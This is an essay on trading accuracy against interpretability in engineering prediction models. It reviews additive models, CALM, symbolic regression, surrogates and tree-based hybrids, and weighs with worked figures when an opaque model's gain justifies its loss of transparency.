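Traditional versions use smooth curves, while an explainable boosting machine builds its curves from trees. For each input in turn, it fits a very small tree to the current errors using only that input, then adds a fraction of the tree's prediction to that input's curve. It repeats this cycle many times. The trees for each input add up to a step-shaped curve, so the engineer still sees only one curve per input.

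The height of a curve is in the outcome's units. If the curve for tempering temperature is at +12 MPa at 600 °C and +4 MPa at 620 °C, the model predicts that the extra 20 °C lowers the outcome by 8 MPa, whatever the other inputs are. The engineer no longer has a single slope to report, and has to judge whether a bump in the curve reflects physics or noise. Correlated inputs cause the same problems as in regression, and curves built from trees stay flat beyond the tested range.

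An additive model cannot represent interactions, so the software can add a few pairwise terms. It ranks pairs of inputs by how much each would reduce the remaining error, and draws each chosen pair as a heat map. If x₁ interacts with x₂, moving x₁ from a to b changes the prediction by

f₁(b) − f₁(a) + f₁₂(b, x₂) − f₁₂(a, x₂),

and every further pair that contains x₁ adds another difference.

Adding pairwise terms quickly makes a model harder to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives an example from hourly bicycle rentals, where a model with pairwise terms spreads the effect of the hour over one curve and seven heat maps. Moving from 8 am to 10 am on a working day lowers predicted rentals by between 257 and 430 for the middle 90% of cases. A reader would have to combine all eight plots to find the figure for a particular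 day.

### Separate curves for separate conditions

The same paper proposes conditionally additive local models (CALMs), which are fitted in three steps and show an interaction as extra curves instead of a heat map.

1. Train an accurate opaque model, by default XGBoost, to find the interactions.
2. For each input that interacts strongly, grow a small tree that splits the data on the other inputs until the input's effect is similar throughout each region. Keep only the trees that help most to reproduce the opaque model's predictions.
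3. Set the opaque model aside and fit one curve per region to the measured outcomes.

For the rentals, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. Changing the hour to 10 am lowers the prediction by 353 on every working day and raises it by 134 on every day off.

These plots can still mislead. The model uses one temperature curve up to 6 am and another from 7 am, so moving the hour from 6 to 7 also switches the temperature curve. This switch and a similar one in another input together add 36 to 334 rentals to the prediction, beyond the change shown by the hour's own curve. The plots mark such points with a dotted line, and a reader who ignores it will misjudge the effect.

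The type of interaction determines which model does better. Three artificial datasets gave these R² values:

| How the effect of one input varies | Curves only | Curves and pairs | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches with the sign of a second input | 0.731 | 0.979 | 0.991 |
| Switches with the signs of two other inputs | 0.476 | 0.711 | 0.990 |
| Changes smoothly with a second input | 0.531 | 0.972 | 0.958 |

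An effect that depends on both material grade and surface treatment would resemble the second row. It involves three inputs at once, so pairwise terms cannot fully represent it.

On 14 real regression datasets, CALM was clearly more accurate than an explainable boosting machine without feature pairs on eight and about equal on six. The version with pairs beat CALM on eight and lost on one, and XGBoost beat CALM on 11. Where XGBoost was ahead of the version without pairs, CALM closed a median of 37% of the gap. CALM added about eight curves on average, while the version with pairs added about 14 heat maps. CALM is therefore a compromise, and an engineer who mainly needs accuracy would do better with the version with pairs.

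When the researchers refitted CALM on five overlapping parts of each dataset, 71% of inputs had the same tree structure every time. That figure includes inputs that never needed a split, so agreement on the interactions themselves may be lower.

In a user study, 25 people answered questions about how the hour affects rentals. They got 54% right with CALM's curves and 34% right with heat maps. The researchers did not balance the order of the two displays, so practice may explain part of the difference. Nearly half of the answers were wrong even with the curves, which is a reason to also put the key effects in a short table of numbers.

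### A formula found by search

Symbolic regression searches for the form of an equation as well as its constants. PySR, the program that Naser used for the concrete formula, starts with many candidate formulas made from the inputs, constants and simple operations. It repeatedly alters and recombines them, favouring those that fit well for their length. The analyst then chooses between short, rough formulas and longer, more accurate ones.

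The resulting formula can fit in one spreadsheet cell and still include curved relationships and interactions. However, an input may appear in several places, so its effect can be hard to see without calculating it. Another run of the search may return a different formula that fits about as well. Ordinary standard errors don't apply, because the program used the data to choose the formula's form.

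Naser points out that engineers already trust formulas fitted to test data. Abrams' law gives the strength of concrete as A/B^(w/c), where w/c is the ratio of water to cement by weight. With Naser's constants for 28-day strength, A = 96.55 and B = 8.2, lowering the ratio from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the predicted strength from 34 to 42 MPa. The constants come from experiments, but the effect of the ratio has a physical explanation. Excess water evaporates and leaves pores that weaken the concrete.

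A formula found by search may have no such explanation. Naser also fitted one to data on 1,260 steel tubes filled with concrete, to predict the axial load each column could carry. The textbook starting point for a short column is

N = A_s·f_y + A_c·f_c,

the steel's area times its yield strength plus the concrete's area times its compressive strength. For a tube 200 mm across with a 5 mm wall, 350 MPa steel and 40 MPa concrete, the steel carries about 1,070 kN and the concrete about 1,130 kN. Making the wall 1 mm thicker, with the same outside diameter, adds about 180 kN. Design codes adjust this sum for slender columns and for the way the tube confines the concrete.

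By default, a symbolic search doesn't require the units to match or each term to represent a load that part of the column carries. Naser uses the steel tubes to illustrate "analysis paralysis", in which predictions improve while understanding of the mechanism declines.

In this case, though, the improvement is doubtful. The paper's table gives the formula a mean absolute error of 232 kN, compared with 194 kN for Eurocode 4 and 203 kN for the Australian and New Zealand code, although Naser says that the formula beats the design codes. On that measure, an engineer who adopted the formula would lose both physical meaning and accuracy. It may be better to keep the code's equation and use the search only to model the ratio of measured to predicted load. Any pattern it finds would show where the code needs correcting.

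### Predicting or describing another model

The word "surrogate" has two meanings in this field. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a fast model that imitates a slow simulation, such as one of air flow over a wing. This kind of surrogate is often opaque. In work on explanation, a surrogate is a readable model that imitates an opaque one.

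Suppose a random forest predicts that a concrete mix will reach 42 MPa, and a linear surrogate of that forest predicts 39 MPa. The surrogate's coefficients explain only the 39, so if the engineer designs with 42, the other 3 MPa are unexplained. Designing with 39 avoids this gap, but the forest's test error no longer applies, so the surrogate needs its own test against measured strengths.

CALM uses XGBoost, an opaque model, to find its regions, but it fits its curves to measurements and makes the predictions itself, so the final predictor is readable.

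### Trees with a line in each leaf

An ordinary decision tree predicts one constant for each group of cases, so it needs many splits to follow even a straight slope. A model-based tree fits a regression in each group instead. One version, SLIM, fits a separate linear model on each side of many possible splits and keeps the split with the smallest total squared error. It repeats this within each group until further splits no longer reduce the error enough. Such a tree could split the mixed battery cells by electrode material and give each material its own slope.

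Each leaf has ordinary coefficients, but a tree with eight inputs and five leaves gives the engineer 40 slopes and five constants to read. The slopes are also less certain. In a leaf with a tenth of the rows, a slope's standard error is about three times as large as in a regression on all the data, and larger still if the split narrows that input's range. Predictions can jump where one leaf meets the next, even if the physical response is smooth.

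Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, compared 12 ways of describing a random forest on 11 simulations and 67 real datasets. They fitted a forest to each dataset and trained most of the readable models on the forest's predictions instead of the measured outcomes. They scored each model on how closely it matched the forest and how well it predicted the real outcomes.

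On the 28 real regression datasets, SLIM matched the forest most closely on 23. A single linear model was among the best three on 14, but did better than SLIM on only three. SLIM also had the best average rank for predicting the measured outcomes. Its advantage grew as the forest's lead over the linear model grew. Where the linear model already did well, splitting the data helped little. Mairhöfer and colleagues recommend the linear model in those cases because one set of coefficients applies everywhere.

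This is sensible advice, but the comparison favours surrogates because the forests had a minimum node size of 10% of the training rows, which makes them much coarser than usual and probably easier to imitate. A SLIM surrogate might follow a normal forest less closely. The results are also mostly rankings, which don't show how much accuracy separates first place from second.

The study doesn't show whether it is better to fit SLIM to a forest's predictions or directly to the measured outcomes. The only model it trained directly on those outcomes was an ordinary decision tree, and SLIM generally predicted better than that tree. But SLIM had a linear model in each leaf, while the decision tree had a constant, which may explain the difference. A fair test would fit SLIM both ways and compare the results.

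A surrogate that closely matches the forest's predictions may still use irrelevant inputs. In one simulation with eight relevant inputs and 92 irrelevant ones, the linear surrogate included all eight relevant inputs, but also about 22 of the irrelevant ones. Mairhöfer and colleagues therefore advise checking which inputs the surrogate and the forest use, as well as how closely their predictions agree.

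### Regression on features from an opaque model

Gosiewska and Biecek's 2020 method, SAFE, uses an opaque model only to prepare the inputs for a regression. It trains the opaque model, plots the model's average prediction against each numerical input, and finds where the prediction shifts. It then divides the input into a few bins at those points. For a categorical input such as material grade, it merges categories that give similar predictions. Finally, it fits a regression to the resulting yes-or-no features.

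In the worked example on credit risk, SAFE divided loan duration into three bins: up to 12, above 12 and up to 30, and above 30. Compared with the first bin, the second multiplied the odds of the predicted class by 1.8 and the third by 3.0. The regression had 25 parameters instead of 49 and scored 0.79, compared with 0.78 for ordinary logistic regression and 0.79 for boosting.

The results varied across the 30 datasets. On electricity prices, features from a tuned boosted model raised logistic regression's score to 0.86, closing well over half of its gap to boosting. On tic-tac-toe positions, features obtained the same way lowered its score from a perfect 1.00 to 0.74. Gosiewska and Biecek found no statistically significant loss of accuracy overall relative to the opaque models, but the features can still lower accuracy sharply on an individual dataset.

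Binning is also awkward for design. If one bin covers furnace temperatures from 600 to 650 °C, the model predicts no benefit from moving within that range and a sudden change at its edge. SAFE also misses interactions because it handles each input separately. An engineer could instead use the plots from the opaque model to choose a logarithm, a square or a bend in the line for the regression, which would still give an effect per degree.

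### A new line for every prediction

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) describes TICL³, a method that combines linear models with TabICLv2, a tabular foundation model. TabICLv2 predicts each training row's outcome without seeing it, and TICL³ fits one linear model to these predictions across the whole dataset. For each new case, TICL³ uses TabICLv2's internal representation to find up to 400 similar training rows and fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on those rows. The final prediction is the sum of the two linear models.

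TICL³ was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2 across 386 classification tests, but it beat the boosting program CatBoost on 266 of them. The table shows the average error on 119 regression datasets, divided by the standard deviation of the test outcomes.

| Model | Scaled RMSE |
|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 0.479 |
| TICL³ | 0.515 |
| CatBoost | 0.537 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.601 |
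| Ridge regression | 0.702 |

TICL³ closes 84% of the gap between ridge regression and the foundation model, while the explainable boosting machine closes 45%. TICL³'s result is strong for a model in which each prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs.

Those weights show how the model calculated the prediction from the inputs, but not why the network selected those 400 rows. If an engineer raises the temperature by 20 °C, the network may select other rows, and the weights will then change. An input with a weight of zero can still affect the prediction by changing which rows the network selects. To find the effect of a change, the engineer has to run the model again at the new setting, as with a forest.

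Eisenberg and colleagues also tested whether the weights identify the relevant inputs, using four artificial classification tasks in which those inputs differ from case to case. On a scale where 1 is perfect, TICL³ averaged 0.54, the best of the readable models tested. LIME, a post-hoc method, averaged 0.71 when explaining TabICLv2 and scored higher on all four tasks. Eisenberg and colleagues note that LIME's figures don't determine any prediction, but an engineer looking for causes cares more about finding the right inputs than about how the prediction was calculated.

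### Is the trade-off an artefact of design?

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that the conflict between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design", because one model can have a readable part and still capture everything that part misses.

In their theory, a readable model has to use concepts whose meaning the user shares, depend on nothing else, and combine the concepts in a way the user can follow. They accept that these restrictions can discard useful information. To recover what is lost, they add a second, opaque part:

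prediction = readable part + opaque correction.

The readable part trains on its own, and the opaque part learns only from what is left over. If both train together, the opaque part can learn effects that the readable part could have represented. In experiments with an unrestricted opaque part, changing a concept affected the output only about a third as much as in a model with no opaque part. Keeping the readable part separate preserved most of the effect.

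The evidence comes from very small language models, with 4 to 10 million parameters, trained on simple stories. A model's perplexity is roughly the number of words it is choosing between at each step. A model that used only its 623 concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary opaque model, and adding the opaque correction closed most of that gap. The experiments therefore show that an accurate model can contain a readable part, but that part was far less accurate by itself.

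An engineer could build the same structure by fitting a regression and then training a boosted ensemble to correct its errors. Suppose the regression has an RMSE of 8 MPa and the combined model 4 MPa. If the remaining errors are unrelated to the ensemble's corrections, those corrections are typically about √(8² − 4²) = 6.9 MPa. The coefficients explain the regression's share of each prediction, but not the corrections.

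Barbiero and colleagues also want a change in a concept to move the full model's output by exactly as much as it moves the readable part. Their language models can change a concept without changing the text. In an engineering table, the concepts are usually the input columns, so changing the water content also changes the opaque part's input. The opaque part's output could stay the same only if it did not use water content at all. If it used none of the columns, its correction would be a constant and would recover no accuracy. The coefficients can stay exact only when the opaque part uses other information, such as a photograph or a raw vibration signal.

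For ordinary tabular data, the correction is more useful as a diagnostic. If an ensemble trained on a regression's errors cannot predict those errors on new data, it has found no structure that the regression missed. If it predicts them well, the engineer can plot the correction against each input to look for the missing curve or interaction, then add it to the regression.

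## When is a small gain in accuracy worth the loss of transparency?

When an opaque model has a slightly lower error than a regression, an engineer should first check whether the difference is likely to hold on new data. If so, the engineer can compare the estimated savings from the lower error with what they might learn from the regression.

### Is the gain real?

Suppose five-fold cross-validation gives a regression and a boosted ensemble the following errors in predicting strength, in MPa.

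| Model | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.00 | 0.35 |
| Boosting | 3.8 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 4.72 | 0.33 |
| Difference | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

The standard error is s/√K, where s is the standard deviation of the scores from the K folds. Under the one-standard-error rule, which *MT-HCCAR* (2024) uses for models that estimate cloud properties, analysts add one standard error to the lowest average error and choose the simplest model whose average error is below the total. Here the limit is 4.72 + 0.33 = 5.05 MPa, so the rule selects the regression. Breiman and colleagues applied the rule to regression trees in 1984 and, according to *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022), reported that it made the trees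 less unstable.

The rule does not account for both models being tested on the same folds. Each model's scores vary a lot because fold 3 was hard for both and fold 1 was easy for both, but boosting won by a similar amount on every fold. The average difference of 0.28 MPa is about seven times its standard error, so the gain is probably real. A modified rule accounts for the correlation between the models' scores. In *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026), a study of nuclear data, the original rule chose models with far too few resonances, while the modified rule came close to the true number.

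Neither version specifies how strong the evidence has to be. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) notes that one standard error is only a convention, and that a one-sided test at the 5% level would require about 1.6 standard errors. Because folds share training rows, the standard error of 0.04 in the table is probably too small, but a difference of seven standard errors is large enough to allow for that.

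The rule also requires agreement on how to rank models by simplicity. The ranking is easy when the models differ in only one setting, such as the width of a support vector machine's kernel, which is the example in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018). It is much less clear whether a random forest is simpler than a neural network.

Measurement error limits how much any model can gain. If repeated tests of one mix scatter by 4.5 MPa, even a perfect model would have an RMSE of 4.5 MPa on new tests, so no model could improve on the regression's 5.0 MPa by more than 0.5 MPa. Drift in the testing machine can also create a false gain. A flexible model may learn that readings from a certain month are high, which improves its predictions of the machine's readings but not of the concrete's actual strength.

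### What a smaller error saves

Engineers often set a design value below the predicted strength, so that few parts turn out weaker than assumed. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 95% of parts will exceed a value 1.64 standard deviations below the prediction. With a standard deviation of 10% of the predicted strength, the margin is 16.4%, and with 9% it is 14.8%.

The design value therefore rises from 83.6% to 85.2% of the predicted strength. If strength is proportional to the amount of material, each part needs about 1.9% less material. On a part with €50 of material, that saves €0.96. A factory would save about €480 a year if it made 500 parts, and about €480,000 if it made 500,000. If the opaque model costs an extra €20,000 a year to run and monitor, the savings exceed that cost above roughly 21,000 parts a year.

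This calculation assumes that the 9% also applies to the parts being designed, but accuracy advantages often shrink in new conditions. It also assumes that the errors are normally distributed. A model with a low RMSE but a few very large errors may need a wider margin than its RMSE implies, so it is safer to use the fifth percentile of the ratio of measured to predicted strength on held-out parts. With 200 held-out parts, this estimate will be rough because only about ten fall below the fifth percentile.

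The same factory might gain more by removing a cause of weakness. Suppose a regression shows that slow transfer from the furnace to the quench reduces strength by 5%, and a trial confirms it. Faster transfer would let the factory use 5% less material, saving €2.50 per part.

Both savings apply to every part, so a larger production run increases them by the same factor. Leaving fixed costs aside, the regression is the better choice if it makes finding such a cause at least 38 percentage points more likely, because 0.96/2.50 is about 0.38. This condition is hard to meet in a mature process whose main faults are already known. It is easier to meet in a new process, or when the removable loss is much larger than the accuracy gap, as it was in the waveguide study.

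### What cost experts chose

Few studies have asked engineers or their colleagues to choose between accuracy and transparency. In *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, Hammann and Wouters (2025) asked 40 cost experts at a German car maker to do so. The experts had at least three years' experience in controlling product costs, and nearly 11 years on average. They had little experience with machine learning, rating it at 2 on a seven-point scale.

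Hammann and Wouters explained three cost models to the experts: gradient boosting, multiple regression and case-based reasoning, which estimates a cost from similar past products. They showed short videos of the models and reported how accurately each had predicted the costs of the next product generation from the company's own records. Each expert then imagined that the planning team had asked for a design change to a car under development, such as a panoramic roof, and that they had to predict the new cost using one of the models.

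| Model | Measured error | Rated accuracy (1–7) | Rated explainability (1–7) | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-based reasoning | 13.8 | 3.25 | 6.69 | 27% |
| Multiple regression | 11.0 | 4.58 | 6.08 | 47% |
| Gradient boosting | 8.8 | 5.85 | 2.67 | 26% |

Boosting had a fifth less normalised mean absolute error than regression, but the experts chose it in only about a quarter of cases, probably because it was much harder to explain. Moving from case-based reasoning to regression improved accuracy and lowered the explainability rating by only 0.6 points, while moving on to boosting lowered it by another 3.4.

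The experts valued explanation only slightly more than accuracy. On a scale from 1 (accuracy matters most) to 10 (explanation matters most), their average answer was 5.68, compared with a midpoint of 5.5. Regression was popular because it did reasonably well on both.

Hammann and Wouters also tested what changes the balance between accuracy and explanation. They varied five features of the project, each with two levels, and gave every expert the same 16 of the 32 possible combinations in random order, which produced 640 answers. The table shows how much each feature moved the average answer towards explanation.

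| Change in the project | Shift towards explanation, in points |
|---|---|
| Estimated cost 20% over target instead of 5% | 0.93 |
| 66 months before production instead of 45 | 0.91 |
| Unpredictable project instead of predictable | 0.41 |
| Whole car instead of one assembly | 0.29 |
| Predecessor product available | −0.19 |

The effects of the target gap and the project phase are clear. The effect of unpredictability is weaker but statistically significant. The whole-car effect is marginal, and the predecessor effect could easily be due to chance. These features and the differences between the experts' backgrounds together explained only about 13% of the variation in the answers.

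The experts' comments help explain the larger effects. When a cost is 20% over target, colleagues question every part and the expert has to identify what is driving the excess, whereas with a 5% gap the expert needs to be sure that it really is 5%. Early in an unpredictable project, one controller saw "no need to calculate down on the last penny" because everything would soon change.

However, the argument about small gaps has a weakness if the measured errors are percentages of cost, because even boosting's average error of 8.8% would then exceed a 5% gap, and none of the models could have resolved it. Some experts also required a minimum accuracy. One rejected case-based reasoning for assemblies because its error was about 20%. Another preferred boosting for uncertain projects because it could quickly price many alternative designs.

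Hammann and Wouters also measured the experts' priorities indirectly, from the model each expert picked and how that expert had rated it. On this measure, only the target gap and the phase still clearly increased the weight on explanation. Unpredictability and the whole-car estimate no longer had a significant effect. Having a predecessor product now significantly reduced the weight on explanation, which Hammann and Wouters had expected it to increase.

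They treat the direct answers as the main result and advise caution with the indirect measure, which requires more assumptions. With only three models to choose from, a modest change in priorities may not change the choice. But the choices matter to anyone who wants to know which model a company will use, and fewer of the features affected the choices than affected the stated priorities.

The study came from one company, which also funded it, and the experts made hypothetical choices. Some may have picked case-based reasoning because it resembled how they already worked. The study is good evidence that a lack of explanation limits the use of opaque models, but it can't show that the experts chose well, because nobody tested whether the chosen models led to better cars or lower costs.

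### Do people understand simple models better?

The experts rated how explainable the models seemed, which may differ from how well they could use them. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) measured understanding more directly. It compared two interpretable and two opaque types of model on each of two policy problems: identifying Portuguese students at risk of failing, and estimating house prices in King County, Washington.

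In one task, participants saw the details of a student or house and had to predict the model's output. In another, they saw the output and had to name the input that contributed most to it. Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between interpretable and opaque models, though the groups with opaque models had the best scores on both tasks.

This is partly because people misread the simple models. When participants saw the diagram of a decision tree, they often named the input at the top as the most important, whether or not it was, despite detailed instructions. An engineer could make a similar mistake with a regression by judging importance from the raw coefficients, whose size depends on the units. Extra information, including SHAP explanations of the opaque models, also confused some participants.

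The result is a reason not to assume that a short equation is easy to understand. It doesn't show that the two kinds of model are equally useful in design, because neither task involved predicting the effect of changing an input, which is what a coefficient shows. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't rule out a moderate one. If each of the 160 observations per group was a separate right-or-wrong answer, the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points.

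### Where opaque models do well

An opaque model is easiest to justify when people need the prediction itself, many times, under conditions they keep checking. Suppose a model estimates a powder's moisture every minute and the laboratory tests a sample every shift. The model makes 1,440 predictions a day, so even a small improvement in accuracy adds up. The staff will also notice within hours if the model begins to fail. They need an alarm for unusual inputs and a record of recent errors more than coefficients.

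An opaque model can be suitable for control because feedback corrects many of its errors before they build up. But the model must correctly predict what happens when the controller changes a setting, so it needs training data in which someone varied the settings deliberately. With such data, a neural network can learn a curved response that a linear controller would miss.

Cost estimation for public works is another repeated task. Quebec's transport ministry tenders more than 700 contracts a year and needs an expected price for each task to judge the bids. Larocque, Boulé and Cappart (2024) worked with the ministry on *Estimating Road Construction Costs with Explainable Machine Learning*, training six kinds of model on data from earlier years and testing them on data from 2021. The chosen models had lower percentage errors than the ministry's experts on seven of eight tasks. For reinforcing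 steel, the model's error was 27% and the experts' was 39%. On the eighth task, organising the construction site, the model's error was 82% and the experts' was 43%.

For each task, Larocque and colleagues chose a model by cross-validation on earlier years, and that model was also the most accurate of the six in 2021, in one case by only 0.05 percentage points. That is surprisingly lucky, but it matters little to the comparison, because the second-best model also beat the experts on the same seven tasks. A single decision tree beat them on only four, so the ensembles' extra accuracy was useful. Larocque and colleagues did not report errors for a linear regression, although they cite earlier work in which linear models beat neural networks when tested on later years.

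The ministry also has to justify its prices, so Larocque and colleagues used SHAP to explain them. Most of the patterns matched what a ministry expert expected, such as lower unit prices for large orders, but steel work was unexpectedly cheaper in the east, although most suppliers are in the south-west. An estimator can investigate such a pattern without changing a design, so a misleading explanation does less harm here than in choosing a furnace setting.

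### Choosing a model for hard magnets

Strong interactions that stay the same across the working range are also a good reason to accept an opaque model. In *Beyond Stoner–Wohlfarth*, Holt, Winkler and colleagues (2026) ran 12,012 simulations of a magnetic cube 50 nanometres wide. They trained models to use three material properties (saturation magnetisation, the exchange constant and the anisotropy constant) to predict the coercive field (the reverse field needed to undo the magnetisation), the remanence (the magnetisation left after the field is removed) and the maximum energy product (a standard measure of a magnet's strength).

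| Model | Coercive field RMSE, kA/m | Remanence RMSE, kA/m | Energy product RMSE, kJ/m³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 950 | 35 | 89 |
| Best established formula | 195 | 53 | 148 |
| Neural network | 103 | 36 | 25 |
| Random forest | 92 | 11 | 17 |
| Formula found by search | 64 | 11 | 18 |
| Gaussian process | 18 | 4 | 2 |

The linear regression's coercive-field error was more than ten times the forest's, even though Holt and colleagues took logarithms of the inputs and outcomes. The data were plentiful and came from fixed physical laws, so the flexible models had little noise to overfit.

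Holt and colleagues chose the random forest although the Gaussian process was more accurate on every outcome. The forest's error was about five times as large for the coercive field and eight times as large for the energy product, but they call the difference "negligible". They argue that the forest is simpler, faster and easier to interpret because it provides feature importances. Speed is a weak argument, since screening 10,000 materials takes a fraction of a second with the forest and several seconds with the Gaussian process.

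The forest's feature importances are not much help either. When Holt and colleagues retrained the forest without the exchange constant, the coercive-field error rose from 92 to 128 kA/m, even though the original forest had given that input only 0.2% of the total importance. They kept the input, but they needed the second fit to see that it mattered.

A better defence of the forest is that the extra accuracy may be worth very little in this application. The simulations describe a perfect, isolated grain, while real magnets reverse at much lower fields because of defects, misaligned grains and heat. Predicting the simulations more accurately doesn't narrow that gap. Screening also needs only a rough ranking, since researchers can simulate the best candidates afterwards. One simulation takes 211 minutes on average, so 10,000 would take one graphics processor about four years. The forest makes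 10,000 predictions in 2.7 seconds, and a separate classifier first rejects inputs outside the training range.

By that reasoning, however, the formula is a stronger choice than the forest. For the coercive field it is

H_c = (0.942 − 0.0921 · ln L/κ) · H_A,

where H_A is a textbook upper limit on the coercive field, κ measures the material's magnetic hardness, and L is the grain's width divided by a length that depends on the material. It had a lower RMSE than the forest, although its average percentage error was slightly higher, at 6.3% against 5.5%. On four real magnetic materials, it came within 6% of new simulations of the coercive field, compared with 12% for the forest. An engineer can also see that it has the same form as an older physical model. Its dependence on grain size is untested, because every simulated grain was the same width.

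### Models inside an optimiser

Engineers sometimes put a fitted model inside an optimisation program that searches for the best design. Fang and Serra (2026), in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, advise running at least a linear regression before training a network for this purpose, and checking the quality of the resulting decisions as well as the predictions.

Computing time is one reason to choose a linear regression over a neural network when the model will be part of an optimization problem. A common type of network unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and then follows a straight line. The solver needs a yes-or-no variable for each unit to represent which side of the threshold its input is on, so twenty units can create up to about a million combinations to search. A linear regression adds one equation and no yes-or-no variables.

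The search also tends to favour designs whose strength the model overestimates. Suppose 100 designs are equally strong and the model's errors for them are independent, with a standard deviation of 4 MPa. The optimiser picks the design with the highest prediction, and that prediction will on average be about 10 MPa too high. Ordinary test error doesn't reveal this because it averages over all the designs, including those the optimiser would never choose.

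Fang and Serra demonstrated the problem with an invented advertising budget, for which they knew the true revenue from any decision. They trained 1,900 networks of different sizes, many with some connections removed, and optimised the budget with each. The chosen budgets usually earned less than the network predicted. Larger networks reduced this overestimate and led to better decisions, but the improvement levelled off while the solving time kept rising.

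More accurate networks generally led to better decisions, with a correlation of 0.79 across all the networks compared and 0.95 among those with the lowest error for their size. Removing connections made networks more accurate as well as smaller, and the largest networks that kept all their connections predicted no better than much smaller ones. Fang and Serra did not include a linear regression in this experiment, so their advice to start with one comes from practical experience rather than a measured result.

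If an optimiser uses a linear regression as its objective and the only limits are a range for each input, it will set every influential input to one end of its range, where failing to model curvature does the most harm. With any type of model, the engineer can restrict the search to input combinations close to the existing data, test the proposed design and refit the model with the result. Averaging several networks also makes the optimiser less likely to choose a design because of one network's error.

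### Why design codes accept some fitted models

Structural design codes contain many formulas that engineers fitted to test results. Some of these formulas have no physical basis, and their coefficients have no physical meaning. Naser argues that it is inconsistent to accept such formulas while rejecting machine-learning models for lacking a physical basis. He attributes the formulas' acceptance partly to "empirical inertia", the trust that builds up over decades of successful use.

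He is right that a lack of physical theory can't be the whole objection, but much of the reply to him is in his own account of why engineers trust code formulas. The formulas are public, committees have refined them over many years, engineers know their limits, and anyone can trace how each variable affects the result. A newly trained forest has none of this history, and a later version may give different answers for the same beam.

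Being able to check a formula by hand is a practical advantage. For example, Naser's paper prints a new formula for concrete strength as 13.64/1.36^(w/c), which can never give more than 13.64 MPa. At a water-cement ratio (w/c) of 0.5 it gives 11.7 MPa, while the older Abrams' law gives 34 MPa. The low values probably come from a slip in writing out the equation, which an engineer with a calculator can find in a minute. A similar slip in preparing the inputs to a random forest could go unnoticed for much longer.

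The gain in accuracy also has to be large enough to matter. For concrete-filled steel tubes, Naser reports a coefficient of variation (the scatter relative to the mean) of 0.16 for the learned formula, 0.15 for Eurocode 4 and 0.44 for the American code. A constant factor can correct a formula whose predictions are too high or too low on average, so the scatter determines the safety margin. By the 1.64 rule, the margins would be about 26%, 25% and 72%. For these columns, the learned formula would be a large improvement on the American code but no improvement on Eurocode 4.

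Naser expects explanation methods and better training to make engineers more willing to use learned models. The explanations are currently a weak basis for a code, since SHAP and LIME gave opposite signs for the same column in his example. A code committee could more reasonably accept a learned model if its developers published it, kept the version fixed, stated the range over which it was tested and derived a safety margin from independent tests. A short learned formula could meet those conditions almost as easily as an ordinary regression. An opaque model could meet them too, but engineers would have to rely on its software and test cases instead of checking the calculation themselves.

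### Using two models

An engineer can sometimes use both kinds of model. A boosted ensemble can predict the strength of each batch, while a regression fitted to the same measurements helps the design team decide what to change. Running both takes more work, and the team has to decide in advance which model's prediction to treat as official.

Disagreements between the regression and the ensemble can be useful. If the ensemble predicts that a hotter furnace will add 2 MPa and the regression predicts a loss of 5 MPa, the team should test the change before adopting it. The regression may have missed a curved relationship, or the ensemble may have learned a pattern found only in the old batches. Agreement is less informative, because both models learned from the same records and may share a bias.

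| Condition | Better choice |
|---|---|
| The gain is no larger than its own uncertainty | Transparent model |
| The process is new and may have large removable losses | Transparent model, followed by a trial |
| Colleagues will question the estimate or change its assumptions | Transparent model, if it meets the minimum accuracy |
| Other engineers must check the calculation by hand | Regression or a short formula |
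| The model will go inside an optimiser | Linear baseline first, then a small network if it leads to better decisions |
| Thousands of routine predictions, with regular checks on inputs and errors | Opaque model, if the saving exceeds its running cost |
| Screening many candidates, with a reliable test for the best ones | Opaque model, unless a short formula ranks them as well |
| Strong, stable interactions and plentiful data | Opaque model, if additive models and formulas are clearly less accurate |
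| A valuable accuracy gain and a design that still needs improving | Opaque model to predict, transparent model to guide changes, and a trial to settle disagreements |
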